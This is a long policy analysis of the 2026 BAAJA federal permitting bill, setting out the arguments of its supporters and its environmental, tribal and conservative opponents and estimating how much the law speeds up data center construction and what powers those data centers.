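Many environmentalists would say that the ACC, as a self-described conservationist group, should be the last to help narrow environmental laws. The Center for Biological Diversity's *185 Groups Slam Permitting Bill's Sweetheart Deal for Data Centers* (2026) warned of "gutting environmental safeguards". The Natural Resources Defense Council's *How to Build an Affordable Energy Future* (2026), written by its leader, recalls that the environmental movement helped create agencies with "the power to say no to deadly chemicals and damaging projects".

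The ACC says that "conservation and efficiency are not opposites". Its chief executive, Danielle Franz, wrote in *The Hill* that a safe environment requires "reducing emissions to mitigate the effects of a changing climate", and counted permitting reform among the Republican policies that do this. The ACC quotes her piece in its October post. Congress wrote the main review laws when the obvious threat to nature was building too much. If the country now has to replace much of its energy system, building too slowly also harms the environment, and so do long review delays. NRDC shares part of this view. In its article, it wants clean energy projects such as the South Fork wind farm in New York to "become the norm".

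Allies also argue that projects would still be reviewed under a faster process. C3 News Magazine complains that the historic preservation law, which makes agencies consider a project's effects on historic sites, now delays conservation projects as well as energy and transmission projects. *New bill seeks to modernize the federal permitting process*, from the conservative environmental group ConservAmerica, defends another proposal, the FREE Act, under which a permit is approved automatically if the agency has not acted on a complete application within 180 days. It says that this "does not eliminate oversight". That is hard to agree with when an agency misses the deadline, because the project would then go ahead without any decision on its merits. BAAJA is a different bill, but this defense of the FREE Act shows how broadly some of the ACC's allies define oversight.

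The ACC makes a good case that delay harms the environment and that defending every review in its present form would be a mistake. It has said much less about what it would keep. Matthews told DeSmog that reform "should not mean a negation of all environmental standards", but Congress could weaken most standards without negating all of them. The comments to Zeldin specify which parts of NEPA to narrow but name no protection that should stay as it is.

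The answer is also stronger for some laws than for others. NEPA only requires a study, so narrowing it can leave pollution limits unchanged. But Section 401 of the Clean Water Act gives states and tribes the kind of power to refuse that NRDC's leader describes. ACC Action's October letter supported confining their decisions to water quality. Under that change, a state could still block a pipeline that would pollute a river, but it could not use its water permit to block a project for other reasons.

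## The case against, from environmental groups, tribes and conservatives

Narrowing Section 401 leaves states and tribes with fewer grounds for refusing a project, which is broadly why ACC Action supports it and BAAJA's opponents object to it. The opponents' other concerns differ. Environmental groups mostly fear the gas plants and pipelines that come with data centers, while tribes are worried about burial grounds and sacred places. Many rural conservatives do not object to gas but want to keep control of their land and water. The two Republican senators who voted no were defending landowners against the transmission lines that Earthjustice wanted built.

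### Environmental groups

On 13 October 2026, 185 organizations wrote to Congress to oppose the bill. Their letter, *Oppose the Permitting Reform Data Center Power Grab* (2026), calls the bill a "massive power grab by Big Tech and the fossil fuel industry". The signatories include Greenpeace USA, Friends of the Earth, the Consumer Federation of America and National Nurses United. They also include some much smaller groups, a few businesses and one signatory listed only as "Concerned Citizen", so the number is a rough guide to the size of the opposition.

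The letter disputes the ACC's prediction that faster permits will bring cleaner power. It argues that developers choose gas because data centers need a lot of electricity quickly and gas plants are fast to build. BAAJA would also let an on-site gas plant sell its surplus power, which makes the plant more profitable. The bill's protections for existing permits might then keep the plant running even if the data center closes or never opens. The letter concludes that permitting reform "will not accelerate clean energy development". That conclusion is probably too strong, since the wind and solar industry supported the bill for its transmission section.

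The letter's other main complaint is about secrecy and lost rights. Developers already use non-disclosure agreements to keep data center plans from the public, and the groups say BAAJA would take away some of the few tools residents have left. It shortens the time for filing lawsuits, narrows who can bring them and makes approvals hard to reverse.

Earthjustice's president, Abigail Dillen, called the bill's transmission section a "genuine policy breakthrough" in *Earthjustice Action Statement on Senate Permitting Bill* (Zniber, 2026), issued by the organization's political arm. But she objected that the rest of the bill "asks too high a price for progress that is in no way guaranteed". She thought the progress wouldn't happen without a president who champions clean energy, and Trump's term runs until January 2029.

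When the sponsors revised the bill just before the first Senate vote, Dillen again praised the "excellent" transmission package but said the core problems remained, according to *Earthjustice Action Responds to Manager's Amendment for Senate Permitting Bill* (Zniber, 2026). In *Congress Tweaks Permitting Bill, But Deal Remains Fatally Flawed* (2026), Earthjustice urged senators to return to the reforms in the new year. Democrats would have had more say over the bill by then, but Republicans had accepted the transmission section as part of a trade, and it is not clear that Trump would have signed the bill without the parts Earthjustice disliked.

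The Sierra Club's executive director, Loren Blackford, said the bill "strips away power from communities and Tribes" and adds to the buildout of fossil fuels (Edwards, 2026, *What BAAJA bill means for data centers*). She asked the House to reject it.

### A halt or stricter conditions

In *The Urgent Case Against Data Centers* (March 2026), Food & Water Watch, one of the groups behind the October letter, calls for "an immediate halt" to the construction of new data centers until the government has a regulatory framework for the industry. The group cites the demand for power and water, higher household bills, noise, lost farmland and the risk that taxpayers will have to rescue AI companies if their investments fail.

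The ACC's advice to developers would not resolve most of this group's objections, which extend to data centers run on cleaner power. The group calls nuclear energy, which the ACC especially favors, dangerous and expensive. It also argues that a data center running on new solar or wind power uses electricity that could otherwise have replaced an old fossil fuel plant.

The argument for a halt is that rules written later may not apply to data centers that companies have already built. But Food & Water Watch wants the framework to deal "fully and adequately" with a list of problems that includes electronic waste, deepfake videos and the dangers of chatbots for children. Congress could take many years to agree on all of that, so a halt meant to be temporary might last a very long time.

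Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill in March 2026 to pause new data centers while lawmakers write rules for AI. Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House energy committee, has also called for a national moratorium.

Other opponents of BAAJA wanted better terms. The America the Beautiful for All Coalition (2026) sent Congress a letter from 62 organizations on 7 November, asking it to remove the most controversial parts of the bill or oppose it. The coalition shares the goal of affordable clean energy. It blames permitting delays on understaffed agencies, incomplete applications, poor planning and developers who talk to communities too late, none of which a shorter deadline for lawsuits would fix. Even some signatories of the 185-group letter described aims that could be met without a halt. Jenna Ruddock of Free Press Action asked for "more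 public oversight and community control" in the Center for Biological Diversity's press release.

### Tribes and historic preservation

Tribal leaders objected most to what BAAJA does to Section 106 of the National Historic Preservation Act, which makes federal agencies consult tribes when a project may affect historic places that matter to them. Section 106 does not give tribes a veto, but it may be a tribe's only formal chance to speak before construction starts on land it lost long ago, where its ancestors may be buried.

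Joseph Rupnick, chairman of the Prairie Band Potawatomi Nation, said his tribe relies on Section 106 to protect ancient burial mounds. He called them "sacred places that connect our people to our history, identity and ancestors" (Wild, 2026, *BAAJA Advances, Despite Outcry from Tribal Nations and Advocates*).

*House passes BAAJA, locking in Trump's attacks on public lands* (Groetzinger, 2026) says that under BAAJA, an agency decides which area a project may affect before consulting tribes, and can move ahead if a tribe doesn't respond within 30 days. Agency staff may not know where the sacred sites are, so they could draw a boundary that leaves one out. A small tribal office with many notices to answer could also miss the deadline without having agreed to anything.

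The America the Beautiful for All Coalition says no tribes were consulted about these changes to a law on consultation. The Senate later amended the bill, and Brent Leggs, president of the National Trust for Historic Preservation, acknowledged "some limited improvements". Buffalo's Fire's *Senate passes BAAJA legislation* (2026) reported that he still opposed it because officials could decide by themselves that a project would not harm a historic site.

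NDN Collective, an Indigenous advocacy group in South Dakota, circulated a letter against the bill, calling it the most direct attack on tribal sovereignty "in our lifetime", according to *Senate Permitting Reform Threatens Tribal Sovereignty* (Heidelberger, 2026). In Minnesota, the Mille Lacs Band of Ojibwe and other tribes said it would weaken their ability to protect sacred sites. MPR News' *Tribal nations in Minnesota object to permitting reform bill* (2026) connects their concern to a proposed nickel mine. The ACC wants faster permits for American mines because AI needs the minerals, and this is one place where that policy could cause local harm. Some oil and gas tribes also spoke out against the bill, Buffalo's Fire found.

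Senator Catherine Cortez Masto, a Nevada Democrat, voted against BAAJA because of its historic preservation changes, even though it included several of her own bills (Sheehan, 2026, *Split Vote*) and Nevada's other senator, Jacky Rosen, voted for it. Cortez Masto said she supported permitting reform, cheaper energy and a stronger supply of critical minerals, but that "there is no reason to threaten Tribal sovereignty to accomplish these goals". She was also disappointed that Republicans would not let the Senate remove the section. Her vote is strong evidence that the tribal objection was more than a pretext for opposing energy projects.

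The same issue divided New Mexico's Democrats. Senator Martin Heinrich sponsored the bill, but the state's other senator, Ben Ray Luján, voted against it because of the concerns of pueblo and environmental leaders. The state's three House members also voted no. Pueblo and tribal leaders watched the House debate from the gallery, and Representative Melanie Stansbury asked her colleagues to look at the leaders' faces before voting, according to *Congress backs divisive reform to foundational environmental laws* (Brown, 2026). Senator Michael Bennet of Colorado cited tribal sovereignty as his reason for opposing the bill at an earlier stage, according to *Federal permitting reform bill supporters win another procedural vote* (Buffalo's Fire, 2026).

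Heinrich says the law strengthens tribal consultation. Many of the people it is supposed to help disagree, so he would need to show how it does, and the 30-day rule makes that difficult.

### Permits that the next president cannot cancel

Public-land groups also object to what they call "forever permits". According to Groetzinger, BAAJA stops agencies from revoking or materially changing most federal permits in effect on or after 6 November 2026, with limited exceptions. Aaron Weiss, who runs the Center for Western Priorities, says later administrations and judges will be able to do very little about most of the permits that the Interior Department now grants. His group expects this to protect drilling, mining and data centers on public land. The America the Beautiful for All Coalition says a permit might also shield its holder from newer pollution standards.

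Wind developers wanted this protection, which covers anyone who holds a federal permit for any energy source. For the next two years, though, Trump's appointees will decide who gets a permit, and they have been much friendlier to oil and gas than to wind. A future Democratic administration could use the rule to protect its own solar and wind permits, but it would also inherit drilling permits it might have wanted to cancel. After the Senate vote, Dillen warned in *Earthjustice Action Responds to Senate Passing Permitting Bill* (Zniber, 2026) that the bill would limit any future administration's ability to undo the harm.

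The Center for Western Priorities did not reject the whole bill. It saw "some positive changes" in the sponsors' November amendment, according to *Senate votes to advance deeply flawed permitting bill* (Groetzinger, 2026). Since the law passed the House, the group has backed a list of fixes from Representative Jared Huffman, a California Democrat. He wants to end the forever permits, restore the courts' power to stop illegal projects and require a full review of any data center on public land. Weiss says Congress could make these changes and still get transmission lines built.

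### Conservatives in rural Texas and Utah

Rena Schroeder, a 62-year-old rancher in Falls County, Texas, cast her first presidential vote for Ronald Reagan. In March 2026, after learning that a huge OpenAI data center was going up south of her property, she asked her local Republican meeting to propose a ban at the state convention. The others said they would accept only regulations, and she left the party. She told The Texas Tribune (2026) that the land is her daughter's inheritance.

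People in other rural districts face the same question as Schroeder. The Tribune found that at least 82 of the data centers planned or under construction in Texas, nearly 60% of the total, are in state House districts that voted for Trump and elected a Republican representative in 2024.

Republican officials in these areas usually ask for less than a ban. State Representative Helen Kerwin called for an "IMMEDIATE PAUSE" on large data centers so the state could study their effects on water and the grid. She later said that she was not against data centers or AI and that even the word "regulation" scared her. She wants to protect the aquifers "not for decades but for generations". Wes Virdell, another Republican representative, said his constituents feared that new high-voltage lines would "destroy the Hill Country".

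Texas counties have very little power to refuse a data center. Brazoria County's commissioners were about to vote down a tax break for a 620-megawatt data center and its gas plant when Matt Sebesta, the county's Republican executive, warned angry residents that the vote would not stop the project. He blamed state legislators, saying "they don't trust us to make those decisions". Representative Cody Vasut has promised a bill to give counties more authority. Other Republicans disagree, including State Senator Paul Bettencourt of Houston, who wants one set of statewide rules because if every county and city had its own, "Stuff would never get built."

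In Utah, opponents were angry about who got to decide. Kevin O'Leary, an investor known from the television show *Shark Tank*, plans a data center called Stratos on 40,000 acres of Box Elder County, a rural and heavily Republican area. It would have its own gas plant and use 9 gigawatts, more than double what the whole state uses. State lawmakers and a state development authority asked the county's three commissioners to hurry. On 4 May 2026, the commissioners left a meeting attended by hundreds of protesters, finished it online, and unanimously approved the project area without taking public comment. New Lines Magazine's *The AI Boom Sparks a Rural Rebellion in Utah* describes residents leaving in tears.

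Brenna Williams, a retired Republican econometrician, was more upset about money than about the environment. The developers would pay an energy tax of 0.5% instead of 6% and get large property tax breaks, though the county had recently raised property taxes on its many retirees. The next morning she went to the county clerk to file for a referendum. Others cared most about water. Utahns had let their lawns die to help save the shrinking Great Salt Lake, and then a report suggested that Stratos might use up to 16 billion gallons a year.

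Ben Abbott, an environmental scientist at Brigham Young University who works on restoring the lake, told the magazine that fears about data centers' water use are largely overblown. Utah's 35 existing data centers use a fraction of a percent of the state's water. But he opposes Stratos because it is on a completely different scale, and says he has seen "Box Elder ranchers and Salt Lake environmentalists working hand in hand" against it.

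These conservatives are defending localism and property rights, two of the ACC's own principles. But their main dispute is with state governments, and BAAJA did not create it. Defeating the federal bill would not have given Brazoria County the power to refuse a data center, nor would it have given Box Elder's residents a chance to speak before the vote.

### Why Hawley and Rounds voted no

The two Republican senators who opposed BAAJA on final passage had reasons closer to the text of the bill. Mike Rounds objected that a transmission line dispute would move from state regulators to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission if the state had not resolved it within 12 months. He said this would be "giving a weighted advantage to the developer", according to Northern Plains News' *Rounds casts only Republican vote against advancing permitting reform bill* (2026). A developer who expects a better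 result from the federal commission has less reason to compromise with a landowner and can wait. Rounds did not mention data centers in that statement, so his vote is evidence of concern about landowners and states' rights, not of opposition to AI.

Senator Josh Hawley opposes both the transmission rules and the data centers. He said that BAAJA threatened farmers' land and favored data centers and industry at their expense, and that the Senate had refused to vote on his amendments to protect them, according to Bommarito Consulting's *BAAJA Passes the Senate, 62–33* (2026). He has fought federal control over power lines for years. *Hawley Fights to Defend Missouri Landowners From a Federal Takeover*, from his office, describes an earlier bill, which he called the Protecting Our Farmers from the Green New Deal Act, to stop the commission from approving lines where state regulators already have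 authority.

In November 2026 Hawley also became the first Republican senator to call for a federal moratorium on data centers. A spokesperson said the moratorium would last until Congress guarantees that data centers won't raise taxpayers' rates, according to a *Washington Examiner* story on VoteWiser's *Josh Hawley* page. That condition is much narrower than Food & Water Watch's.

The American Farm Bureau Federation, the largest farmers' organization, was also disappointed that the Senate would not consider amendments on property rights, according to KXEL's *Farm Bureau disappointed Senate didn't address property rights concerns* (2026). The federation later published *Farmers Applaud Senate Passage of Protections for Landowners*, so senators may have addressed part of this complaint after the vote on BAAJA.

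### Where the opponents part ways

Nearly all of BAAJA's opponents dislike how Congress passed it. The bill never had a committee hearing or vote, and the House allowed no amendments. Senator Raphael Warnock, a Georgia Democrat who voted to advance the bill and then against it, also objected to the lack of amendments and wanted more local input on data centers. The opposition campaign No Dirty Data Center Deal said the bill would harm tribal nations, endangered species, clean water and "local autonomy".

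But no single amendment could have satisfied all these critics. Earthjustice wants more transmission, while Rounds and Hawley voted against the federal authority that helps to build it. Environmental groups also distrust the states to protect wildlife. The America the Beautiful for All Coalition objected to letting states take over the lead role from federal agencies when a project may harm an endangered species. Many conservatives would consider that local control.

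Hawley and the environmental groups would also regulate data centers in opposite ways. He and Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, sponsored the GRID Act, which would require data centers to have their own power source so they don't raise other customers' bills, according to Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026). Developers in a hurry would probably build on-site gas plants, which the 185 groups most want to prevent.

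Tribal sovereignty is different from local control. Tribes deal with the federal government as nations, and many of their sacred places are outside their reservations, so giving more power to the nearest county could leave a tribe worse off.

### Can communities still object?

Supporters of BAAJA deny that it silences anyone. Heinrich says it keeps important environmental protections, and Todd Snitchler, who heads a trade association for power suppliers, told Edwards that it would get infrastructure built "without weakening environmental protections". In the House debate, Representative Bruce Westerman, an Arkansas Republican, said the critics "aren't concerned about the environment, they're concerned about their bottom line", arguing that lawsuits have become a business for them. Even if that is true of professional litigators, it doesn't apply to Rupnick, who wants to protect his ancestors'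 graves.

Most data centers depend on state and local approval, and BAAJA does not change zoning rules. In February 2026, the city council of San Marcos, Texas, refused to rezone land for a $1.5 billion data center, and the new law would not stop another city from doing the same. Opponents also still have 150 days to sue over a federal environmental review. The Center for Biological Diversity's warning that approval would be all but certain "regardless of community opposition" is therefore an exaggeration for most data centers.

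It is closer to the truth for the pipelines that supply them and for projects on public land, where the federal government decides and a county or city may have no vote. Opponents of these projects have less time to sue. If they win, a judge can order a new review but generally can't pause construction over flaws in the first one, according to Groetzinger.

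## Does the new law speed up data centers?

BAAJA will probably help some data centers open sooner, mainly by speeding up approval of the pipelines and transmission lines that supply them. It does much less about the approvals that most often stop a data center altogether, because those come from local and state governments. On federal land, however, a federal agency decides on the whole project, so the new rules apply to all of it.

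The law differs somewhat from the bill that its sponsors published in September. They released a revised version on 7 November. *What's in the Senate permitting bill* (2026), from the Environmental Policy Innovation Center, compares the two versions. The late revisions made limited improvements on historic preservation but kept the main changes to reviews, lawsuits, water permits and transmission. Heatmap's analysis after the Senate vote described each of these main changes.

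### Environmental reviews

The Congressional Research Service (2026) points out that finishing a NEPA review does not automatically grant or deny a permit. A faster review therefore helps a developer only if the agency also decides on the permit faster.

BAAJA reduces the number of reviews. The Congressional Research Service's *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA) of 2026* (2026), a summary of the September text, says the bill lengthens the list of decisions that do not count as a "major federal action" and so do not require NEPA review. An agency can also combine two or more categorical exclusions to cover one project, for example one for an access road and another for a power line. And it can skip its own review if a state, a tribe or another federal law has already required an equivalent one. Bookbinder (2026), an environmental lawyer who opposed the bill, objects that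 the September text set no quality standard for the substitute review.

The bill also set strict deadlines that a developer could enforce in court. According to Bookbinder, senior career officials responsible for a late review would have to spend at least half their working week fixing the problem, and the head of the agency could not travel more than 25 miles on official business until it was fixed. He questions whether these penalties are constitutional. He wrote in October, before the sponsors revised the bill, so the details may have changed.

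The new law may save less time than the old four-year average suggests, because Congress had already created a faster option in 2025. A developer that paid 125% of a review's estimated cost could get an environmental assessment within 180 days or a full impact statement within a year, according to the law firm Van Ness Feldman. A company spending billions of dollars on a data center can easily afford that. But paying did not speed up the separate procedures for historic sites and endangered species. BAAJA changes both, so developers in a hurry may gain more from those changes than from the new NEPA rules.

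These changes will take time. The September text gave agencies 180 days after enactment to rewrite their NEPA procedures, which would set the deadline at about 1 June 2027. The Army Corps of Engineers, which issues most wetland permits, had already replaced its procedures in July 2025 with *Procedures for Implementing NEPA; Processing of Department of the Army Permits* (2025). Its staff may now have to learn a second new system in two years, which could slow some permits before it speeds them up.

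### Lawsuits over reviews

Opponents of a project now have 150 days to sue over a NEPA review, down from six years. Bookbinder dislikes the bill but thinks the shorter deadline matters less than it seems to, because people who have followed a review know within weeks whether they want to challenge it and usually file quickly.

Other changes to lawsuits could save more time. In the version Bookbinder analyzed, NEPA cases go straight to a federal appeals court, so developers no longer have to wait for a trial court to rule. Only people who commented on the review can sue, and only over issues they raised, so a neighbor who hears about the project after the comment period closes cannot challenge the review. That is a serious loss when developers use non-disclosure agreements to keep their plans quiet.

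The biggest change is to what happens when opponents win in court. Before BAAJA, courts could choose between remedies but usually canceled a decision that rested on a seriously faulty review, according to *Judicial Review and the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA)* (Hite, 2025). Under BAAJA, the court sends the review back to the agency, and the permit stays in force while the agency corrects the review. Courts also cannot issue a preliminary injunction, which stops work during a case, because of a NEPA violation. A company could finish a pipeline before the agency finishes correcting its study of the pipeline's effects.

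Supporters of these limits say the threat of a lawsuit does harm even when nobody sues. The Institute for Progress' *Breaking the NEPA Litigation Doom Loop*, which examines a similar rule in the SPEED Act, argues that developers cannot predict whether they will be sued or how long a case will last, so investors charge more for the risk and some projects never get proposed. The think tank also acknowledges that a blanket ban on canceling permits has downsides. Sankar (2026), writing for Earthjustice in *The permitting bill will let the Trump administration ignore NEPA*, objects more strongly, warning that the law will be "virtually impossible to enforce".

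Sankar has a point that an agency has less reason to do a careful study when it knows its permit will survive. But the old system was already weaker than either side tended to admit. In a footnote, Bookbinder concedes that courts had become "far more reluctant" to cancel permits over NEPA errors, especially after the Supreme Court told them in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025) to give agencies substantial deference. The case concerned a railway that would carry oil, and the justices also let the agency leave the effects of drilling and refining that oil out of its review. By the same logic, an agency reviewing a gas pipeline may not have to study the data center it would supply.

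Opponents can still win in court under other laws. The climate advocacy group C2ES Action (2026), which supported BAAJA, hired the law firm Arnold & Porter to analyze the text that the Senate passed. The firm concluded that, with some exceptions, courts keep most of their power to grant relief under the laws that govern the permits themselves. For example, if a wetland permit violates the Clean Water Act, a judge can still cancel it.

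Few data centers will ever face a NEPA case, so the new limits will help a few projects a great deal but make no direct difference to most. Federal appeals courts decided 32 NEPA cases in 2025, on projects of every kind, compared with an average of 23 a year since 2006, according to the National Association of Environmental Professionals. The count understates the amount of litigation because it leaves out trial courts and cases that ended early.

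### Water permits and endangered species

Section 401 of the Clean Water Act used to give states broad grounds for refusing a project. In 2017, Washington State refused to certify a coal terminal on the Columbia River that would have exported about 44 million metric tons a year. According to the Oregon State Bar (2026), the state cited "significant unavoidable adverse impacts", which included train traffic and noise as well as harm to the water. States could also delay a project until the developer gave up. New York first blocked the Constitution pipeline in 2016. The company behind it tried again, but withdrew its application in November 2025 after the state kept asking for more data and studies.

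Under BAAJA, states must base their decisions on water quality. How much power they lose depends on what "water quality" covers. Arnold & Porter's lawyers say it includes a state's official uses for a river, such as fishing or swimming, so a state could still act against a project that would spoil them. They also say courts will demand stronger evidence from a state that refuses a project or adds conditions, a hurdle they call "likely meaningful" but "by no means insurmountable". *What BAAJA Would Do to Clean Water Act Section 401* (2026), published on Legal Planet, a blog run by two California law schools, says the bill "needlessly takes an ax" to a key protection for streams and rivers.

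For data centers, the change matters most where a state government wants to stop a gas pipeline. Heatmap notes that some Democratic governors had used the old rule to block pipelines. The narrower rule will save little time in Texas and other states that welcome pipelines, because those states were unlikely to block them anyway.

Permits under the Clean Water Act will also last ten years instead of five. The longer term helps a developer who is building a large campus in stages, because the permit is less likely to expire before the last building goes up, though it doesn't shorten the first application. It may also help smaller projects that rely on nationwide permits, which the Corps issues in advance for common types of work that fill only a little wetland. The Institute for Progress' *How the Permitting Deal Works* (2026) lists more certainty for these permits among the bill's aims.

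The longer permits do nothing for the dozens of new data centers that have been able to skip the wetland permit altogether.

BAAJA also changes who checks for harm to endangered species. A federal agency normally has to consult the Fish and Wildlife Service, or its marine counterpart, before it issues a permit that may affect a protected species. States can now take over that job. The effect will depend on which states volunteer and how many biologists they employ. A state eager for investment might finish its reviews quickly, but it might also be too ready to find that a project does no harm.

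### Permits that are hard to revoke

Before BAAJA, a new administration could often reopen or cancel a permit granted by an earlier one, within the limits of each law. Section 1401 now bars changes that would interfere with a project's construction or its "operation at normal capacity". It covers projects with non-federal sponsors, which include nearly all data centers.

Seventeen state attorneys general warned Senate leaders on 9 November that this could force future administrations to keep unlawful permits that nobody had had a chance to challenge. Bookbinder said the September text would put companies with a federal permit "completely beyond" the law's reach, because the government could hardly enforce any environmental statute against them.

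Arnold & Porter's lawyers read the version the Senate passed more narrowly. That version exempts court orders and any action taken under an "applicable law or regulation". In their view, the government can therefore still inspect a site, fine its owner and apply new pollution rules that cover everyone. They also doubt that the bill protects permits that were never final or never made public. Their reading is plausible, but a supporter of the bill paid for it, and the exemption is so broad that it might cancel much of the rule. If an agency can revoke a permit whenever some regulation allows it to, the protection that wind developers wanted is weak. Courts will have to decide how far the exemption goes.

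Either way, the rule does not get anyone a permit sooner, but it does make investing in a permitted project safer. ClearPath Action's *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (S. 5653)* (2026) lists a permit that "holds once it's granted" among the bill's main benefits. A typical data center on private land gains little from this. Its only federal permit may be for filling a wetland, and revoking that permit would have little effect by the time the next president took office if the wetland had already been filled. The protection matters more to pipeline owners and to data centers that depend on a federal right-of-way.

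### Transmission planning

Grid operators have mostly planned transmission lines within their own regions, and a state could often block a line that its neighbors wanted. BAAJA requires regional operators to coordinate their planning, according to ABC News' *How bipartisan permitting bill could reshape the energy landscape, including data centers* (2026). Heatmap adds that utilities and grid operators will have to plan and build a much larger grid. Developers can also take a stalled line to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission under the 12-month rule that Senator Rounds opposed. The federal government will still have less power to push through transmission lines than it has long had for gas pipelines.

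Long transmission lines take years to plan, route and build even with every permit, so they are unlikely to help a data center due to open in 2028. Some other parts of the transmission section could work sooner. The Institute for Progress lists changes to the interconnection queue, the waiting list for new power plants that want to join the grid, and rules to promote equipment that gets more out of existing lines. In the long run, the transmission section may speed up data centers more than any other part of the law, because so many are waiting for power. But data centers will have to pay for the grid upgrades they need, which could discourage some developers from connecting.

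### A hypothetical 500-megawatt data center

Suppose a developer wants to build a 500-megawatt data center on private farmland. The developer has to fill a wetland that the Clean Water Act still covers, and plans an on-site gas plant that needs a new interstate pipeline. The developer files all the applications on the same day and starts work when the last approval arrives.

The months in this table are invented to show how the steps fit together. They are not forecasts.

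| Approval | Who decides | Old rules | BAAJA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoning and building permits | County | 12 months | 12 months |
| Air permit for the gas plant | State | 12 months | 12 months |
| Wetland permit | Army Corps, with state certification | 15 months | 9 months |
| Gas pipeline | Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, with state certification | 30 months | 22 months |
| Use of federal land, if any | Bureau of Land Management | 36 months | 20 months |

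On private land, the developer waits 30 months under the old rules and 22 under BAAJA. All eight months saved come from the pipeline. The wetland permit also arrives six months earlier, but that doesn't shorten the total wait because the developer is still waiting for gas.

If an existing pipeline already has enough gas for the site, BAAJA shortens the wait by only three months, from 15 to 12. The wetland permit is no longer the slowest step, but the county and the state take as long as they did before. If the county refuses to rezone the farmland, BAAJA saves no time, because the project can't go ahead.

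Lawsuits could change these results a lot. Under the old rules, if neighbors sued over the Corps's environmental review and won, the court might have canceled the wetland permit and stopped work for months. Under BAAJA, the developer can keep building while the Corps corrects its review. But the 150-day limit would probably do little for the pipeline, because the Natural Gas Act already gives opponents only 60 days to go to court after the commission's final decision and requires them to file in an appeals court.

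If the same data center were on federal land, the developer would need the Bureau of Land Management's permission to use the site, and that decision would bring the server halls and the gas plant under federal review along with the wetland. County zoning usually would not apply, though the state would still issue the air permit. If the project includes the pipeline, the new law cuts the wait from 36 months to 22, saving 14 months instead of eight.

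The federal-land figures are the least reliable in the table, because the old process could already be much faster than 36 months. The developer could have paid for a one-year impact statement, and the bureau approved an AI data center in June 2026 without any new review. BAAJA may help a developer on federal land less by speeding up the approval than by making it hard for opponents and the next president to undo.

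### Local refusals

Heatmap Pro, Heatmap's data service, counted more than 100 data center projects, worth over $260 billion in proposed investment, that were canceled in 2026 after significant local pushback. It also found that the vast majority of canceled data centers fail because they cannot get a permit from a city, county or state. BAAJA does not change the power of these governments to decide on permits or pass moratoria.

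This is good evidence that local refusal is the main reason data center projects are canceled, but it has limits. A project canceled after protests was not necessarily canceled because of them. The developer may also have run short of money or power, or may have proposed several sites and always meant to drop some. Some developers may have moved their projects to a friendlier county. The dollar figure is less reliable than the count because it adds up what developers said they would spend.

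The figures also count only cancellations, so they leave out a data center that waits two extra years for a pipeline or a transmission line. Heatmap reports more than 2,800 data centers in the works, about 28 for every one that developers canceled this year. Neighbors have not stopped most of these, and many are waiting for power. Local permits probably decide whether most data centers get built, while access to power has more effect on when they open, which is what BAAJA mostly affects.

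Both sides' simplest claims about the law are therefore wrong. Some supporters said it would not help data centers in any way, which Heatmap flatly rejects. Opponents who called it a data center bill gave the impression that federal law was what kept developers from building. Kevin Chen, a lawyer at Foley Hoag who has studied the bill's effects, told Heatmap that it was "sort of a mixed bag" for the industry. He said many of the changes to environmental law would help data centers, but only "in theory".

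### Data centers on federal land

Green describes BAAJA as a bill that would make data centers easier to build. That description fits federal land best, but few developers have sought to build there so far. Fewer than 1% of proposed data centers are on federal land, according to Heatmap. Conservation advocates have found 17 applications to the Bureau of Land Management, about 0.6% of the 2,800 projects in the works. They have good reason to look hard for such applications, so they probably haven't missed many, but their count leaves out land belonging to other agencies, such as the Department of Energy and the military.

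Federal sites are often expensive to develop because many have no large power line, water supply or road nearby. Heatmap cites a review by the research organization RAND, which found that providing the missing infrastructure could cost as much as the data center itself. Faster permits do not reduce that cost, so a rush onto remote public land seems unlikely, at least while private land with better connections is available.

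The small numbers are not entirely reassuring, as a case in Boulder City, Nevada, shows. The local government blocked a data center there in the summer of 2026, and the Bureau of Land Management then sought to let the developer build on a federal parcel next to the community. BAAJA leaves the kind of local power the town used alone, but the developer may be able to get around it by building on the federal parcel.

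The bureau acted months before BAAJA existed, so the law did not create this route, but it makes the route safer for a developer. If the bureau approves a project like this under the new rules, residents will have less time to challenge the environmental review, and a successful challenge will not stop construction. That weakens the argument that towns have nothing to fear from the law because it does not change zoning.

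Building a data center on federal land can reduce a community's influence even when the community wants the project. In McCracken County, Kentucky, officials welcomed a data center on a federal site, but the location left them in a weaker position to bargain for a good community benefits agreement, a contract in which a developer promises benefits such as jobs or money for local services. A county can ask for a lot in return for zoning approval, but it has to rely on goodwill when the developer doesn't need that approval.

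These cases matter most in the West. The federal government owns about 80% of Nevada, so many towns there have public land at their edge, often close to the town's roads and power lines. Building on that land avoids much of the cost that makes remote federal land unattractive. Even if the national share stays below 1%, a western town that votes down a data center may not be able to keep one off the federal land next to it.

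## What will power the data centers, and at what environmental cost?

The ACC expects faster permits to bring nuclear, geothermal and renewable power, but more than 80% of the on-site generation that companies have announced for data centers would run on gas, according to S&P Global, a market research company. The ACC's prediction is more likely to hold for data centers that connect to the grid, because most of the new power projects waiting to join it are wind, solar or storage.

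### Clean power and the gas boom

In 2024, data centers got about 40% of their power from gas, 24% from wind and solar, 20% from nuclear and 15% from coal, according to *The Power Behind AI*, a study by Bird, Bernhardt and colleagues for the Environmental Integrity Project, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter enforcement of pollution laws. AI has since set off the biggest boom in gas plant construction ever, because developers can't build wind and solar farms fast enough to meet demand. Utilities and the federal government are also keeping old coal plants open past their planned retirement dates, according to ABC News' *As gas plants rise to power AI, renewable energy allies are fighting* (2026).

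ABC News reports that Google and other technology companies are also investing billions of dollars in solar, wind, geothermal, nuclear and batteries. But buying the output of a nuclear plant that is already running adds no new electricity, and the plant's other customers have to find theirs elsewhere. New reactors and advanced geothermal plants do add power, but few are likely to open before the 2030s, so they can't do much for a data center that needs electricity in 2027.

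Developers have quick alternatives to gas. Michael Thomas, who runs the data firm Cleanview, reported in February 2026 that Google was building large data centers quickly without on-site gas plants. Thomas presents this as proof that other developers could do the same, though few have Google's money or long experience buying clean power.

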